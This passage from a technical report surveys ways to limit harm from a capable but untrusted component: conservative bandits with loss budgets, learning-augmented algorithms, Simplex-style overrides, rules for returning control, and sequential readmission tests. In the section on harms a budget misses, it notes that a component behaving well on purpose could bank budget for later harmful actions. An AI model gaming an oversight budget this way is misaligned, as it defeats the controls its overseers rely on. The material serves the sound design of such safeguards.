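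A manager may not need the constraint to hold in every round. Garcelon and colleagues study a rule that has to meet it only at regular checkpoints. The rule allows a trial if using the default from then until the next checkpoint would make up any shortfall. With a default of 0.5, α at 0.1 and a checkpoint every 100 rounds, the company can make ten trials immediately. Even if they all earn nothing, 90 default rounds bring in the required 45. The company learns earlier for the same maximum loss, but the checkpoints must be predictable. If an inspector may come at any time, the constraint has to hold in every round.

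### When both components' results are visible

In a bandit problem, choosing the default reveals nothing about how the alternatives would have performed. Some organisations can get that information without acting on the alternatives. A firm that forecasts electricity demand, for example, can run a new forecasting system alongside the old one, act on the old forecast and score both the next day. Researchers call this *full information*, and it allows protection against falling behind the default with almost no loss in performance.

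Ordinary learning methods do not provide that protection automatically. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two forecasters. One earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the other earns 0, 1, 0, 1. Both end with half the available reward. A method that shifts weight towards whichever is ahead tends to favour a forecaster just before it earns nothing. After T rounds, the method has earned less than either forecaster by an amount on the order of √T.

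Even-Dar and colleagues showed how to avoid this with an algorithm that stays close to the default at first and moves away more aggressively only as the forecasters' results diverge. It never falls more than a constant amount behind the default, however long it runs, and its regret compared with the best forecaster is only logarithmic factors larger than usual.

Sani, Neu and Lazaric, in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, extended the idea to a default that may itself learn. Their algorithm, (A,B)-Prod, needs only two weights. The fallback's weight stays at 1 − η, where η is a small number. The capable component's weight w starts at η. In each round:

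1. Let the capable component act with probability w/(w + 1 − η), and the fallback otherwise.
2. Observe the losses of both, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply w by 1 + ηd, where d is the fallback's loss minus the capable component's loss.

The combination cannot fall far behind the fallback. The two weights add up to 1 at the start. If the capable component acts with probability p, each round multiplies their sum by 1 + ηpd, where pd is the combination's expected gain over the fallback in that round. Because log(1 + x) is never more than x, the logarithm of the final sum is at most η times the total expected gain. The sum can't fall below 1 − η, because the fallback's weight stays at 1 − η. The total expected gain is therefore at least log(1 − η)/η, which for any η up to one half means an expected loss of no more than 2 log 2, or about 1.4 units, over the whole trial.

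With 10,000 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.015, so the capable component acts in 1.5% of rounds at first. If its loss is 0.3 lower than the fallback's in every round, its share reaches half after about 920 rounds. The drawback is slower adoption, which may leave the combination's total loss as much as 607 units above the capable component's, out of a possible 10,000.

Sani and colleagues mainly intended the benchmark to be a risky strategy and the alternative to be a cautious learner. A designer of a switching rule has to make the cautious system the benchmark instead, because the guarantee is different for each role. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) shows that the choice of roles can determine whether regret stays constant or grows with the square root of time. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) applies Sani and colleagues' algorithm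 to bidding in auctions, to limit losses relative to one specified bidding strategy.

A constant limit is sometimes possible even when the organisation sees only the result of the action it took. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves this for a default that uses every option some of the time. If the default uses each option with probability at least q, the expected shortfall is at most 1, and regret compared with the best option is of the order of √T/q, apart from logarithmic factors. The condition is necessary because the organisation learns nothing about the capable component from a default that never uses it. An organisation could redefine its default as "the fallback, with 1% of tasks going to the capable component", but the guarantee would then exclude losses on that 1%. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) studies decisions that combine several items and gives a weaker guarantee,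 in which the shortfall grows logarithmically with time.

### Different cases, changing states and limits on every round

In practice, the best action differs from case to case. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) describe each action by a list of features, such as the customer's age and the product on offer, and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Trying one action then provides information about all actions with similar features. For a fixed chance of failure, the reward lost to caution stays below a limit that does not grow with the length of the trial. If the chance of failure must shrink as the trial gets longer, this loss grows logarithmically with the trial's length.

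The bandit model also assumes that one round does not affect the next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption, which creates two difficulties. An action can earn enough now and still lead to a state from which good results are impossible. Using the fallback also may not rebuild the budget, because the fallback is now acting in a state it would never have reached by itself. For example, a new pricing system might drive away a shop's regular customers, and restoring the old prices would not bring them back immediately.

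Their algorithm therefore evaluates a whole plan before starting it, using a pessimistic model of what will follow. The proof assumes that the system is *ergodic*, meaning it can eventually get from any state to any other under any plan. This assumption rules out permanent damage. If damage can be permanent, the designer needs a safe set as well as a budget.

Some researchers replace the running total with a limit on every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) requires the expected reward in each round to be at least 1 − α times the default's, so good results in earlier rounds cannot offset a trial's expected loss. With a default of 0.5 and α at 0.1, an untested option that might earn nothing would never qualify. The learner instead makes small random changes to the default action. If a blend's reward is the weighted average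 of its parts' rewards, 90% default and 10% unknown earns at least 0.45 even if the unknown part is worthless. This method suits a heating controller, which can move slightly away from its usual setting, but not a loan decision, where each application is either approved or rejected.

A limit on every round can still allow uneven losses between agents. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several agents share one constraint on their average reward, so one agent could do badly in every round while the others made up for it.

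*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports experiments with learners that find out only which of two items a user prefers. The protected version of one learning method had 1.39 times the regret of the unprotected version. For a second method, the protected version had 2.69 times the regret, but the unprotected learner stayed below the required level for about the first 190 rounds. Using only the default led to about 3.5 and 2.5 times as much regret as the two protected versions, respectively.

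Protection does not always increase the total loss. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested a method for choosing among controllers in simulations of a quadrotor and a building. The two other methods started with no penalty for exceeding the constraint budget, so they exceeded it early and had lower regret at first. They then overcorrected repeatedly. On the quadrotor, the new method finished with a regret of 57, compared with 94 and 88 for the other two.

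### Harms that a budget does not prevent

The main objection to a loss budget is that it limits the total shortfall, not the harm from a single action. In the running example, the fallback earns 0.6 tasks' worth of value per task, so with α at 10% the budget allows a loss of up to 60,000 tasks' worth a year. If the capable component is used for everything, it takes 100 harmful actions a year, each losing 300 tasks' worth of value, but it still earns far more than the fallback. It therefore meets the constraint easily on average, and the budget would not prevent any of the harmful actions.

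The mathematics also assumes that the worst trial earns zero. Here a harmful action leaves the organisation about 300 tasks worse off. To cover that loss, it would need about 5,000 fallback tasks before each trial, instead of nine. If a harmful action set it back 30,000 tasks, it would need 500,000 fallback tasks, or six months' work, for one trial. Even then, the budget would only ensure that the organisation could absorb the loss.

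The rule becomes more permissive as the capable component completes harmless tasks. Each one adds 0.36 to the budget, so 100,000 of them would allow a loss of 36,000 tasks. A component that behaved well on purpose could build up the budget in the same way.

A budget is suitable when each loss is small compared with the total, the organisation can measure the loss soon afterwards, and later gains make up for it. Lost clicks, late deliveries, refunds and wasted stock usually qualify. Slow measurement is a problem because the rule has to count every unfinished trial as a complete loss. A lender that learns after two years whether borrowers repay would use up its budget long before it learned anything.

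Deaths, leaked medical records and the loss of an aircraft need a hard limit, because no later gain reverses them. So does any loss large enough to bankrupt the organisation, since it would not survive to earn the money back. A hard limit is also needed when the people harmed are not the ones who benefit, as when a hospital gives one patient a fatal dose while serving others faster.

Many systems need both a hard limit and a loss budget. A hospital that tries out a new dosing program can block any dose above a fixed limit, then use a budget for smaller losses such as longer stays and extra nursing time. The hard limit also makes the budget more reliable because it caps the loss from any one trial.

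## Limiting the worst case when the advice may be wrong

A loss budget averages results over many rounds. But sometimes an organisation has to act on a single piece of advice, such as a forecast of how long it will need a machine, with no record to judge the advice by. Computer scientists study this problem under the name *algorithms with predictions*. The capable component is an adviser, often a machine-learning model, that is usually right but comes with no guarantee. The fallback is a plain algorithm that ignores the advice and has a guarantee, but often gives mediocre results.

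These researchers divide a rule's cost by the lowest cost possible with knowledge of the future, whereas a loss budget measures results against the fallback. *Consistency* is the highest value of that ratio when the advice is right, and *robustness* is the highest value however wrong the advice is. Lower is better for both. Robustness involves no assumption about why the advice is wrong, so it covers a broken sensor as well as a saboteur.

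### Renting or buying

A skier who does not know how long the season will last can rent skis for one unit a day or buy them for 100. A company faces the same choice when it can pay for cloud servers as it uses them or reserve them for a year.

A skier who knew how long the season would last would buy on the first day if it were at least 100 days, and otherwise rent. Without that knowledge, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. At worst, this plan costs 199 instead of 100, just under twice the ideal cost.

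Following a forecast blindly gives the best possible result when the forecast is right. But suppose skis cost as much as 100 days of rental. A skier who trusts a wrong forecast pays 100 times as much as necessary by buying skis for a season that ends after one day, and ten times as much as necessary by renting throughout a 1,000-day season. The second ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

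Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, proposed a rule that follows the advice only part of the way. The designer picks a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower λ means more trust. If the adviser predicts at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. If the adviser predicts fewer, the skier waits until day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200, and the extreme cases are:

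| Prediction | Actual season | Cost under the rule | Ideal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | Ends on day 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | Under 100 days | Rent only | The same | 1 |
| Short | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

With λ = 1/2, the rule therefore costs at most 1.5 times the ideal if the advice is right and at most three times the ideal if it is wrong. The skier does worst when the season ends just after they buy. For a purchase price b, buying on day λb costs about b + λb in total, which is 1 + λ times the ideal if the season is long and 1 + 1/λ times the ideal if it ends that day. Waiting until day b/λ to buy costs about b + b/λ, also 1 + 1/λ times the ideal.

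| λ | Purchase day if the prediction is long | Purchase day if it is short | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 125 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 (no trust) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

Advice is often only slightly wrong. In a corrected version of the paper, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) show that with λ = 0.5 the ratio is at most 1.5 + 2η/OPT, where η is the error in days and OPT is the ideal cost. If the ideal cost is 100, this guarantee is better than the 2 available without advice when the forecast is off by less than 25 days.

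In their simulations, seasons lasted between 1 and 400 days. On average, the rule beat the best randomised rule that uses no advice until the standard deviation of the forecast errors reached about 200 days. The test favoured the rule, though, because about three-quarters of the seasons lasted at least 100 days. Even a large error therefore often left the forecast on the correct side of that threshold.

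Choosing the purchase day at random improves consistency from 1.5 to about 1.22, with robustness still at about 3. But these figures are averages over the random choice. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on one of the first 40 days, with a 2% chance of buying on the first. A skier who buys on the first day and sees the season end that evening has paid 100 times the ideal cost. A designer who needs a limit on every case should use a fixed purchase day.

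### Why no rule can avoid the trade-off

Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that these guarantees are essentially the best possible. For rules that do not randomise, the argument is short and also appears in two earlier papers. Suppose the adviser predicts a very long season, and following the rule must cost at most 1.5 times the ideal if the prediction is right. The skier can then spend at most 150, so must buy by day 51. If the skier buys on day 51 and the season ends that day, the total is 150 when the ideal was 51, a ratio of 2.94. Buying earlier makes the worst ratio higher. As the price of skis rises relative to a day's rent, this lower limit on the worst ratio approaches 3.

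For randomised rules, Wei and Zhang treated the chance of buying on each day as a variable, which makes consistency and robustness linear constraints. Solving them shows that a rule with a robustness of 3 cannot have a consistency below about 1.22.

This frontier stays the same when the adviser improves, because robustness has to hold even for the worst adviser. A better adviser only makes the good case more frequent. By contrast, a better warning signal does shift the measured trade-off curve described earlier.

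The frontier also holds when the adviser proposes actions, as a capable component does, instead of forecasts. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) studies a network problem that includes rent-or-buy as a special case. It proves that, for fixed rules, a robustness of 1 + 1/λ again requires a consistency of at least 1 + λ.

A designer can also limit the worst case by fixing a window of days and letting the adviser choose when to buy within it. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) calculates that a purchase costs at most r times the ideal exactly when it falls between day b/(r − 1) and day b(r − 1). For b = 100 and r = 3, the window runs from day 50 to day 200.

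Two rules on the frontier can behave very differently when the advice is slightly wrong. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that optimal rules can be brittle in this way. Suppose a skier with a forecast of 60 days plans to buy on day 61, when the season should be over. Day 61 is inside the window, so the guarantees of 1.5 and 3 still hold. But if the season lasts one day longer than forecast, this skier pays 160, while a skier who planned to wait until day 200 pays 61. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) finds that a rule whose results worsen gradually as the error grows may have to give up some consistency or robustness.

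The severity of the trade-off depends on the problem. In one problem, a computer must run several jobs of unknown length while keeping the sum of their finishing times low. Without predictions, giving every unfinished job an equal share of the processor guarantees a sum of at most about twice the lowest possible, which is the best guarantee available. With correct predictions, running the shortest job first achieves the lowest possible sum. Kumar and colleagues run both methods at once. If each gets half the processor's speed, consistency is 1.5 and robustness is 4. For two jobs, Wei and Zhang found a better method whose robustness never exceeds 2, even as its consistency approaches 1. With n jobs, however, any method that achieves the lowest possible sum when predictions are correct can produce a sum n times the lowest possible when they are wrong.

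### Following the better of two algorithms

Buying skis is a single decision, but many systems can switch repeatedly between the adviser's plan and the plain algorithm's plan, and each switch has a cost. For example, an ice-cream machine set up for vanilla makes chocolate less efficiently, but changing its settings also has a cost.

*Online Optimization with Uncertain Information* (Mahdian, Nazerzadeh and Saberi, 2012) combines an optimistic algorithm with a cautious one. The designer chooses where the combined algorithm's guarantee falls between those of the two, but has to work out a new combination for each kind of problem. Spaeh and Ene credit a 2007 paper by Mahdian and colleagues with the first algorithm with predictions for a related advertising problem.

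Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, use a more general method that dates from 1994. For two algorithms it works as follows:

1. Simulate both algorithms from the start, and keep a running total of what each would have cost alone.
2. Set a limit, and follow one algorithm until its total reaches the limit.
3. Double the limit and change to the other algorithm. If its total is already above the new limit, double the limit again and stay with the present one.
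4. Repeat step 3 whenever the total of the algorithm in use reaches the limit.

Suppose the adviser's plan costs 20 a day, the plain algorithm costs 5, and the first limit is 100. The rule follows the adviser for five days, then switches to the plain algorithm with a limit of 200. The plain algorithm's total, counted from day one, reaches that limit on day 40. By then the adviser's total would be 800, above its next limit of 400, so the rule stays with the plain algorithm. If the switch cost 125, the rule's total cost by day 160 is 1,000, compared with 800 for the plain algorithm alone.

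In the worst case, where the two algorithms keep overtaking each other, the rule costs at most nine times as much as the cheaper one. The proof assumes that switching algorithms never costs more than the sum of their totals so far. Each earlier stage, including the switch into it, cost at most its own limit plus the previous one, so if the current limit is L, the earlier stages together cost less than 1.5L. The latest switch cost at most L/2 plus the current algorithm's total at that moment, and following that algorithm since then has added the increase in its total. The rule's total cost is therefore less than 2L plus the current algorithm's total, which is at most L. If the current algorithm is the cheaper one, its total was already at least L/4 when the rule last left it, so 2L is at most eight times its total, and adding that total makes nine. If the other algorithm is cheaper, its total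 is at least L/2, so the rule's total cost, at most 3L, is at most six times as much.

A randomised version does much better over long periods. It gives each algorithm a weight, lowers the weight of whichever has the higher cost, and switches between them only as often as needed to match the weights. Its expected cost is at most 1 + ε times that of the lower-cost algorithm, plus an amount on the order of D/ε, where D is the highest possible cost of one switch. A smaller ε brings its long-run cost closer to that of the lower-cost algorithm but increases the fixed amount. If D can be as large as the whole ideal cost, this version offers little.

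Antoniadis and colleagues tested the randomised version on caching, in which a computer must decide what to delete from a small, fast memory when it needs room. They used records of bicycle hire in place of memory requests. One predictor was a model fitted to data from a different service, and the other counted how popular each item had been. The table gives the number of times the computer had to fetch a missing item, divided by the lowest possible number.

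| Method | With the ill-fitting predictor | With the popularity predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, a plain algorithm without advice | 1.861 | 1.861 |
| Follow the advice blindly | 2.277 | 1.739 |
| Randomised change between advice and Marker | 1.885 | 1.831 |
| Trust&Doubt | 1.847 | 1.774 |

The combination removed nearly all the damage from bad advice but also lost about three-quarters of the benefit of good advice. Trust&Doubt, which Antoniadis and colleagues designed for caching, kept most of that benefit. When advised to delete an item, it follows the advice until someone requests that item. It then ignores that line of advice for the rest of a set interval, and the next interval is twice as long. The adviser therefore loses little influence after a single mistake but loses it quickly after repeated ones.

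### Choosing how much to trust the adviser

The right λ depends on how good the advice is, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, a rule can't base λ on an error that nobody has observed yet. It has to use the adviser's stated confidence or its past results.

*Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) uses stated confidence. Suppose a calibrated adviser gives a probability p that the season will be long. Buying on day 100λ then has an expected ratio of at most

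p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/λ)

which is lowest when λ = √((1 − p)/p). Ignoring the advice and buying on day 100 has an expected ratio of about 1 + p, because the plain rule is ideal in a short season and costs twice the ideal in a long one. The two are equal, at 1.8, when p is 80%. Below that level of confidence the skier should ignore the advice. At 90%, the skier should buy on day 33, for an expected ratio of at most 1.6. At 99%, the purchase moves to day 10 and the ratio falls to 1.2. The paper's rule also includes an allowance for errors in calibration.

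This method minimises the average cost, so the worst case gets worse as the adviser's confidence rises. At 99% confidence, λ is 0.1, and a wrong forecast can raise the cost to 11 times the ideal. An organisation that can't accept a cost above three times the ideal should keep λ at 0.5 or higher, however confident the adviser is.

A forecast can also give a probability for each possible season length. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies the rent-or-buy problem when the skier doesn't know how accurate such a forecast is. In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026), an opponent may corrupt each piece of advice with a fixed probability, so the designer can plan for advice that is bad some of the time instead of always or never.

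Other methods learn from results. *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (2023) used repeated rent-or-buy problems to learn how far to rely on forecasts that come with a stated uncertainty. *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) adjusts the degree of trust in forecasts while a machine is running. A forecast's error is known only some steps later, so the controller divides the steps into several interleaved learning problems, one for each step of delay.

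*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes a system that estimates what type of adviser it has and updates that estimate by Bayes' rule as the adviser's reliability changes. In a simple case, an adviser is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. Three right answers raise the chance that it is a good one from 50% to 85%, and one wrong answer then lowers it to 54%. The system can also decide when to ask for advice, since asking has a downside.

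*AdaSwitch* (2025) covers systems that can switch repeatedly between following a forecast and ignoring it. It requires earlier decisions to have only a limited influence on later results, so that a period of bad advice does not ruin all the results that follow.

### Where the guarantees fail

All of these theorems require a measurable loss, and the doubling rule also requires knowing what both algorithms would have lost. In the running example, suppose each uncompleted task counts as a loss of one. The fallback alone would lose 400,000 a year, and the capable component would lose 130,000, including its harmful actions. A rule that follows whichever has the lower loss would therefore let nearly all the harmful actions through, as a loss budget would.

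If each harmful action were as bad as losing 30,000 tasks, the capable component would lose the equivalent of about 3.1 million tasks a year. The guarantee limits losses only to nine times the fallback's, or 3.6 million, so it would allow the organisation to use the capable component for everything. That is reassuring only if the organisation could survive a loss of 3.6 million.

Antoniadis and colleagues' model allows single steps with unlimited costs, but only because the algorithm sees the cost of each step before choosing what to do. The organisation in the example does not know in advance which actions are harmful, so a single action could do too much damage for any later change of plan to limit.

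The theorems also assume that a wrong decision can be corrected with a bounded loss. A skier who buys too early loses at most the price of the skis. But if a delivery firm sells its vans because a forecast predicts a collapse in demand, replacing them may cost far more than the firm has lost so far.

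## Deciding when to hand control back

The designer also needs a rule for when the capable component may act again after an override. The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the warning signal falls below the threshold that triggered the override. Hobbs and colleagues call a system with this rule *unlatched*. In a *latched* system, the fallback stays in charge until a separate release condition is met.

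### Why a single threshold makes a system flicker

Suppose the danger score stays at a threshold of 50, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Half the readings are above the threshold, so control switches at about half of all checks, or about five times a second if there are ten checks a second. *Eureka* (2026) describes the same problem in an AI system that chooses between a general and a specialised way of working, where small estimation errors can make the system oscillate if it uses the same threshold to switch in both directions.

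Flicker can also happen without noise. If a driving program follows other cars too closely, the fallback brakes and opens a gap. The score falls, the program gets control back, and it closes the gap again.

Besides wearing out machinery, flicker can make a system unstable. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) simulated a system with four controllers, each stable when used alone. But the paper's equations imply that if two of them alternate at every step, a deviation can grow by about 18% every two steps, or more than fivefold in 20 steps. A Simplex rule with an accurate safe set would still prevent harm because it checks every step, but a rule based on a warning signal lacks this protection.

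### Four remedies and what they cost

A permanent switch ends flicker, but the organisation loses the capable component after the first override, even a needless one. With a manual reset, a person can investigate before returning control, but the capable component is idle in the meantime. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that early Simplex designs disabled the advanced controller after it proposed an unsafe action and kept it disabled until someone re-enabled it.

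Another remedy is to use two thresholds, which control engineers call *hysteresis*. The rule might override when the score rises above 53 and return control only when it falls below 47. In the noisy example, each change then needs an error of three standard deviations. That happens about once in 740 checks, so control changes hands about every 74 seconds. If the score can't move faster than two points a second, at least three seconds must pass between changes. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a gap guarantees a minimum time between changes. The organisation gives up the capable component's advantage while the score falls from the upper threshold to the lower one.

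The designer can also directly set a minimum time for each controller to stay in charge. In the example from Nakamura and colleagues, a deviation may grow to 5.2 times its size after a switch, but that limit then shrinks by 22% a step. After seven steps, the limit is 5.2 × 0.78⁷, or 0.91 times the original deviation, apart from new disturbances. So the deviations remain bounded if each controller stays in charge for at least seven steps. When the researchers removed this minimum and chose costs that encouraged rapid switching, the deviations and the total cost became much larger. In a test without such costs, removing the minimum made little difference.

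All four controllers were stable, so any of them could safely stay in charge. An override rule should apply the minimum time in control only to the fallback, because otherwise it couldn't stop a harmful action that the capable component proposed soon after regaining control.

In the running example, the loose setting leads to an override on about one task in 99. The table shows what happens if each override takes the capable component out of service for a while, assuming overrides occur at random.

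| Rule for returning control | Tasks done by the fallback after each override | Capable component's share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Return at the next task | 1 | 99% |
| Minimum time of 20 tasks | 20 | 83% |
| Manual reset after an hour | 114 | 46% |
| Manual reset after a day | 2,740 | 3% |
| Permanent switch | All | Almost none |

A slow return is therefore affordable only if overrides are rare or the organisation reserves it for serious cases.

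Waiting longer to return control can still be worthwhile when each change of control takes time. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) studied robots that ask a human supervisor to take over. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, used a single threshold on the predicted difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's. LazyDAgger uses the same prediction to decide when to call the supervisor, but it returns control only when the difference between the robot's proposed actions and the supervisor's actual actions falls below a lower threshold.

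In three simulated tasks, this reduced changes of control by 46% to 79%. The researchers then had a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials per method:

| Method | Successful trials | Changes of control | Supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 | None | None |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

SafeDAgger often returned control before the supervisor had got the robot past the difficult part. LazyDAgger needed nine more supervisor actions but 32 fewer changes of control, so it takes less of the supervisor's time whenever a change takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. There were only ten trials, but the difference in successes is large.

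### Neural Simplex

Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to return control automatically and to correct the capable component, a neural network, while the fallback acts. They propose two conditions for switching back:

- A simulation shows that the neural network could control the system for a set number of steps without triggering another override.
- The system is far enough from any state in which the rule would override.

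Their simulated rover, which has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, uses the distance condition. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The neural network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover covers the extra 0.4 m in five steps at top speed, so the fallback cannot take over again immediately.

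The return condition doesn't affect safety here, because the decision module still checks every proposal against the safe set. A poorly chosen condition only causes more switching. With a fallible warning signal, however, every return creates new chances to miss a failure.

While the fallback acts, the neural network runs in *shadow mode*, meaning that it proposes actions but the system does not carry them out. At each step:

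1. The network proposes an action, with some random variation added so that it explores alternatives.
2. A simulation works out where that action would have led.
3. The action gets a large penalty if it would have triggered an override, and otherwise a score for performance.
4. The training program updates the network.

Phan and colleagues could have trained the network to copy the fallback, but it might then have performed poorly too. They also tested training without a penalty for unsafe proposals, using two learning algorithms to train controllers for a balancing task. Whenever a controller proposed an unsafe action, they substituted the fallback's action and used that as the training example. All 1,000 test runs of each controller then included an unsafe proposal. When they penalised unsafe proposals instead, no test run included one. An override that replaces unsafe actions without penalising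 them can therefore prevent the capable component from improving.

In the main rover experiment, the fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and acted for about 71,000 steps, which gave the network the same number of updates. The researchers then tested the network without a fallback from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached the target in 865 runs and made an unsafe proposal in 100. After retraining, those numbers were 970 and 8. With three million extra steps of ordinary training instead, they were 879 and 78. Retraining in shadow mode was more efficient because it concentrated on situations near the point of override.

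Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, using a controller they had deliberately undertrained. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Retraining in these simulations used an accurate model, and they left it to future work to set statistical limits on the improvement. The retrained rover still proposed unsafe actions in about 1% of runs, so it needed the override even after retraining.

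### Switching with regret guarantees

Neural Simplex needs a model of the system, but Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, study linear systems with unknown equations. The system must pass through a sequence of modes, as a patient might go through a series of treatments. The algorithm receives the next mode only after the system enters the current one, and it must choose how to control the system in each mode and how long to stay there.

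Each mode has a fallback controller that is known to be stable. The algorithm uses it until

(n + c)^¼ ≥ log(2dt/δ)

where n is the number of steps spent in that mode so far, t is the total number of steps, d is the number of quantities that describe the state, δ sets the permitted chance of error and c is a constant. From then on, a learned controller can take over, and the proof shows that it is stable with high probability. The right side grows so slowly that the fallback acts in a shrinking share of the periods between switches.

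The algorithm also calculates the minimum stay from its data. At first it may stay longer than necessary because its estimates are uncertain, which adds to its regret relative to a controller that knows the equations. With M modes and S switches, the regret is on the order of M^¼ S^¾, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for "malignant" switches, which tend to make later switches more costly. Without that term, the average regret per switch halves when the number of switches increases sixteenfold.

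This return condition depends on the amount of data, not on how often the learned controller succeeds. That is reasonable when only the numbers in a linear equation are uncertain, but the condition would not reveal a component that fails for a reason the equation leaves out.

### Blending in place of a hard switch

A designer can avoid abrupt changes by mixing the two components' actions. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats ordinary Simplex as a weighted sum in which one weight is always 1 and the other 0, and lets the weights vary. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use the formula

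action taken = (1 − λ) × capable component's action + λ × fallback's action

with

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge. The system learns p, and a higher p delays the increase in the fallback's influence until closer to the edge. With p = 5, the fallback has a weight of 8% when the margin is 0.5 and 36% when it is 0.2. With p = 1, the weights are 38% and 71%. At the edge the fallback always has full control, so a hard switch remains as a last resort.

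Blending helps a component that is still learning. Under a hard override, the result depends only on the fallback's action, so it gives the component no information about how to improve its own actions. Cao and colleagues compared blending with a hard switch in four simulated tasks, with five runs of each. On a quadrotor, blending earned an average return of 741 with no safety violations, while the hard switch earned 17.5 with 50 violations. On glucose control, neither method had any violations, and the hard switch earned slightly more. For a walking robot, the difference in returns was small compared with the variation between runs.

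*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that randomly chooses either the baseline's action or the learner's, instead of averaging them. The learner's chance of acting depends partly on its estimated performance, but a schedule eventually raises that chance to 100% and removes the baseline. The method makes training more efficient, but the researchers state that it does not enforce safety constraints. A fixed schedule is a poor way to return control after a harmful action, because the untrusted system regains control at the set time even if the fault remains.

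Blending can also combine two safe actions into an unsafe one. If the capable component steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, the average steers straight into the tree.

### A sequential test for readmission

If an override happened because the situation was dangerous, control can return when the situation is safe again. Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground, and it can start another recovery if the pilot is still unconscious. But if the component itself may be faulty, the organisation also needs evidence that it now fails rarely.

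The statistician Abraham Wald developed a suitable test in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, for example 0.1% and 1%.
2. Start with a ratio of 1.
3. After each run without a failure, multiply the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a clean run is slightly more likely at the lower failure rate.
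4. After each failure, multiply the ratio by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
5. Return control when the ratio reaches 20. If it falls to 1/20, stop and repair the component. Otherwise, continue.

The ratio reaches 20 after 332 clean runs. A component with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 72% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 3.6%. Each failure divides the ratio by ten, which takes about 254 more clean runs to make up. Two failures in the first 179 runs end the test.

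A ratio of 20 means that a successful test multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 20. If the override left operators believing that the higher rate was four times as likely, a successful test changes the odds to five to one in favour of the lower rate, not 20 to one.

In the running example, the break-even failure rate would be about 0.1%, so the organisation should compare 0.01% with 0.1%. The test then takes 3,327 clean runs, or a little over a day's work. If the organisation required the test after every override in the loose setting, the capable component would do only about 3% of the tasks. If it required the test only after a confirmed harmful action, which happens about once in 10,000 tasks, the share would be up to 75%.

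### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Operators usually watch results as they arrive and are tempted to stop when the results look good, which can invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Suppose they require 332 clean runs in a row and restart the count after every failure. A component with a 1% failure rate will eventually pass, after about 2,700 runs on average.

Wald's ratio avoids this problem because earlier failures continue to count. At a true failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier per run is

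0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins, because otherwise the average holding would exceed one coin. So a component with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the operators check. Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*.

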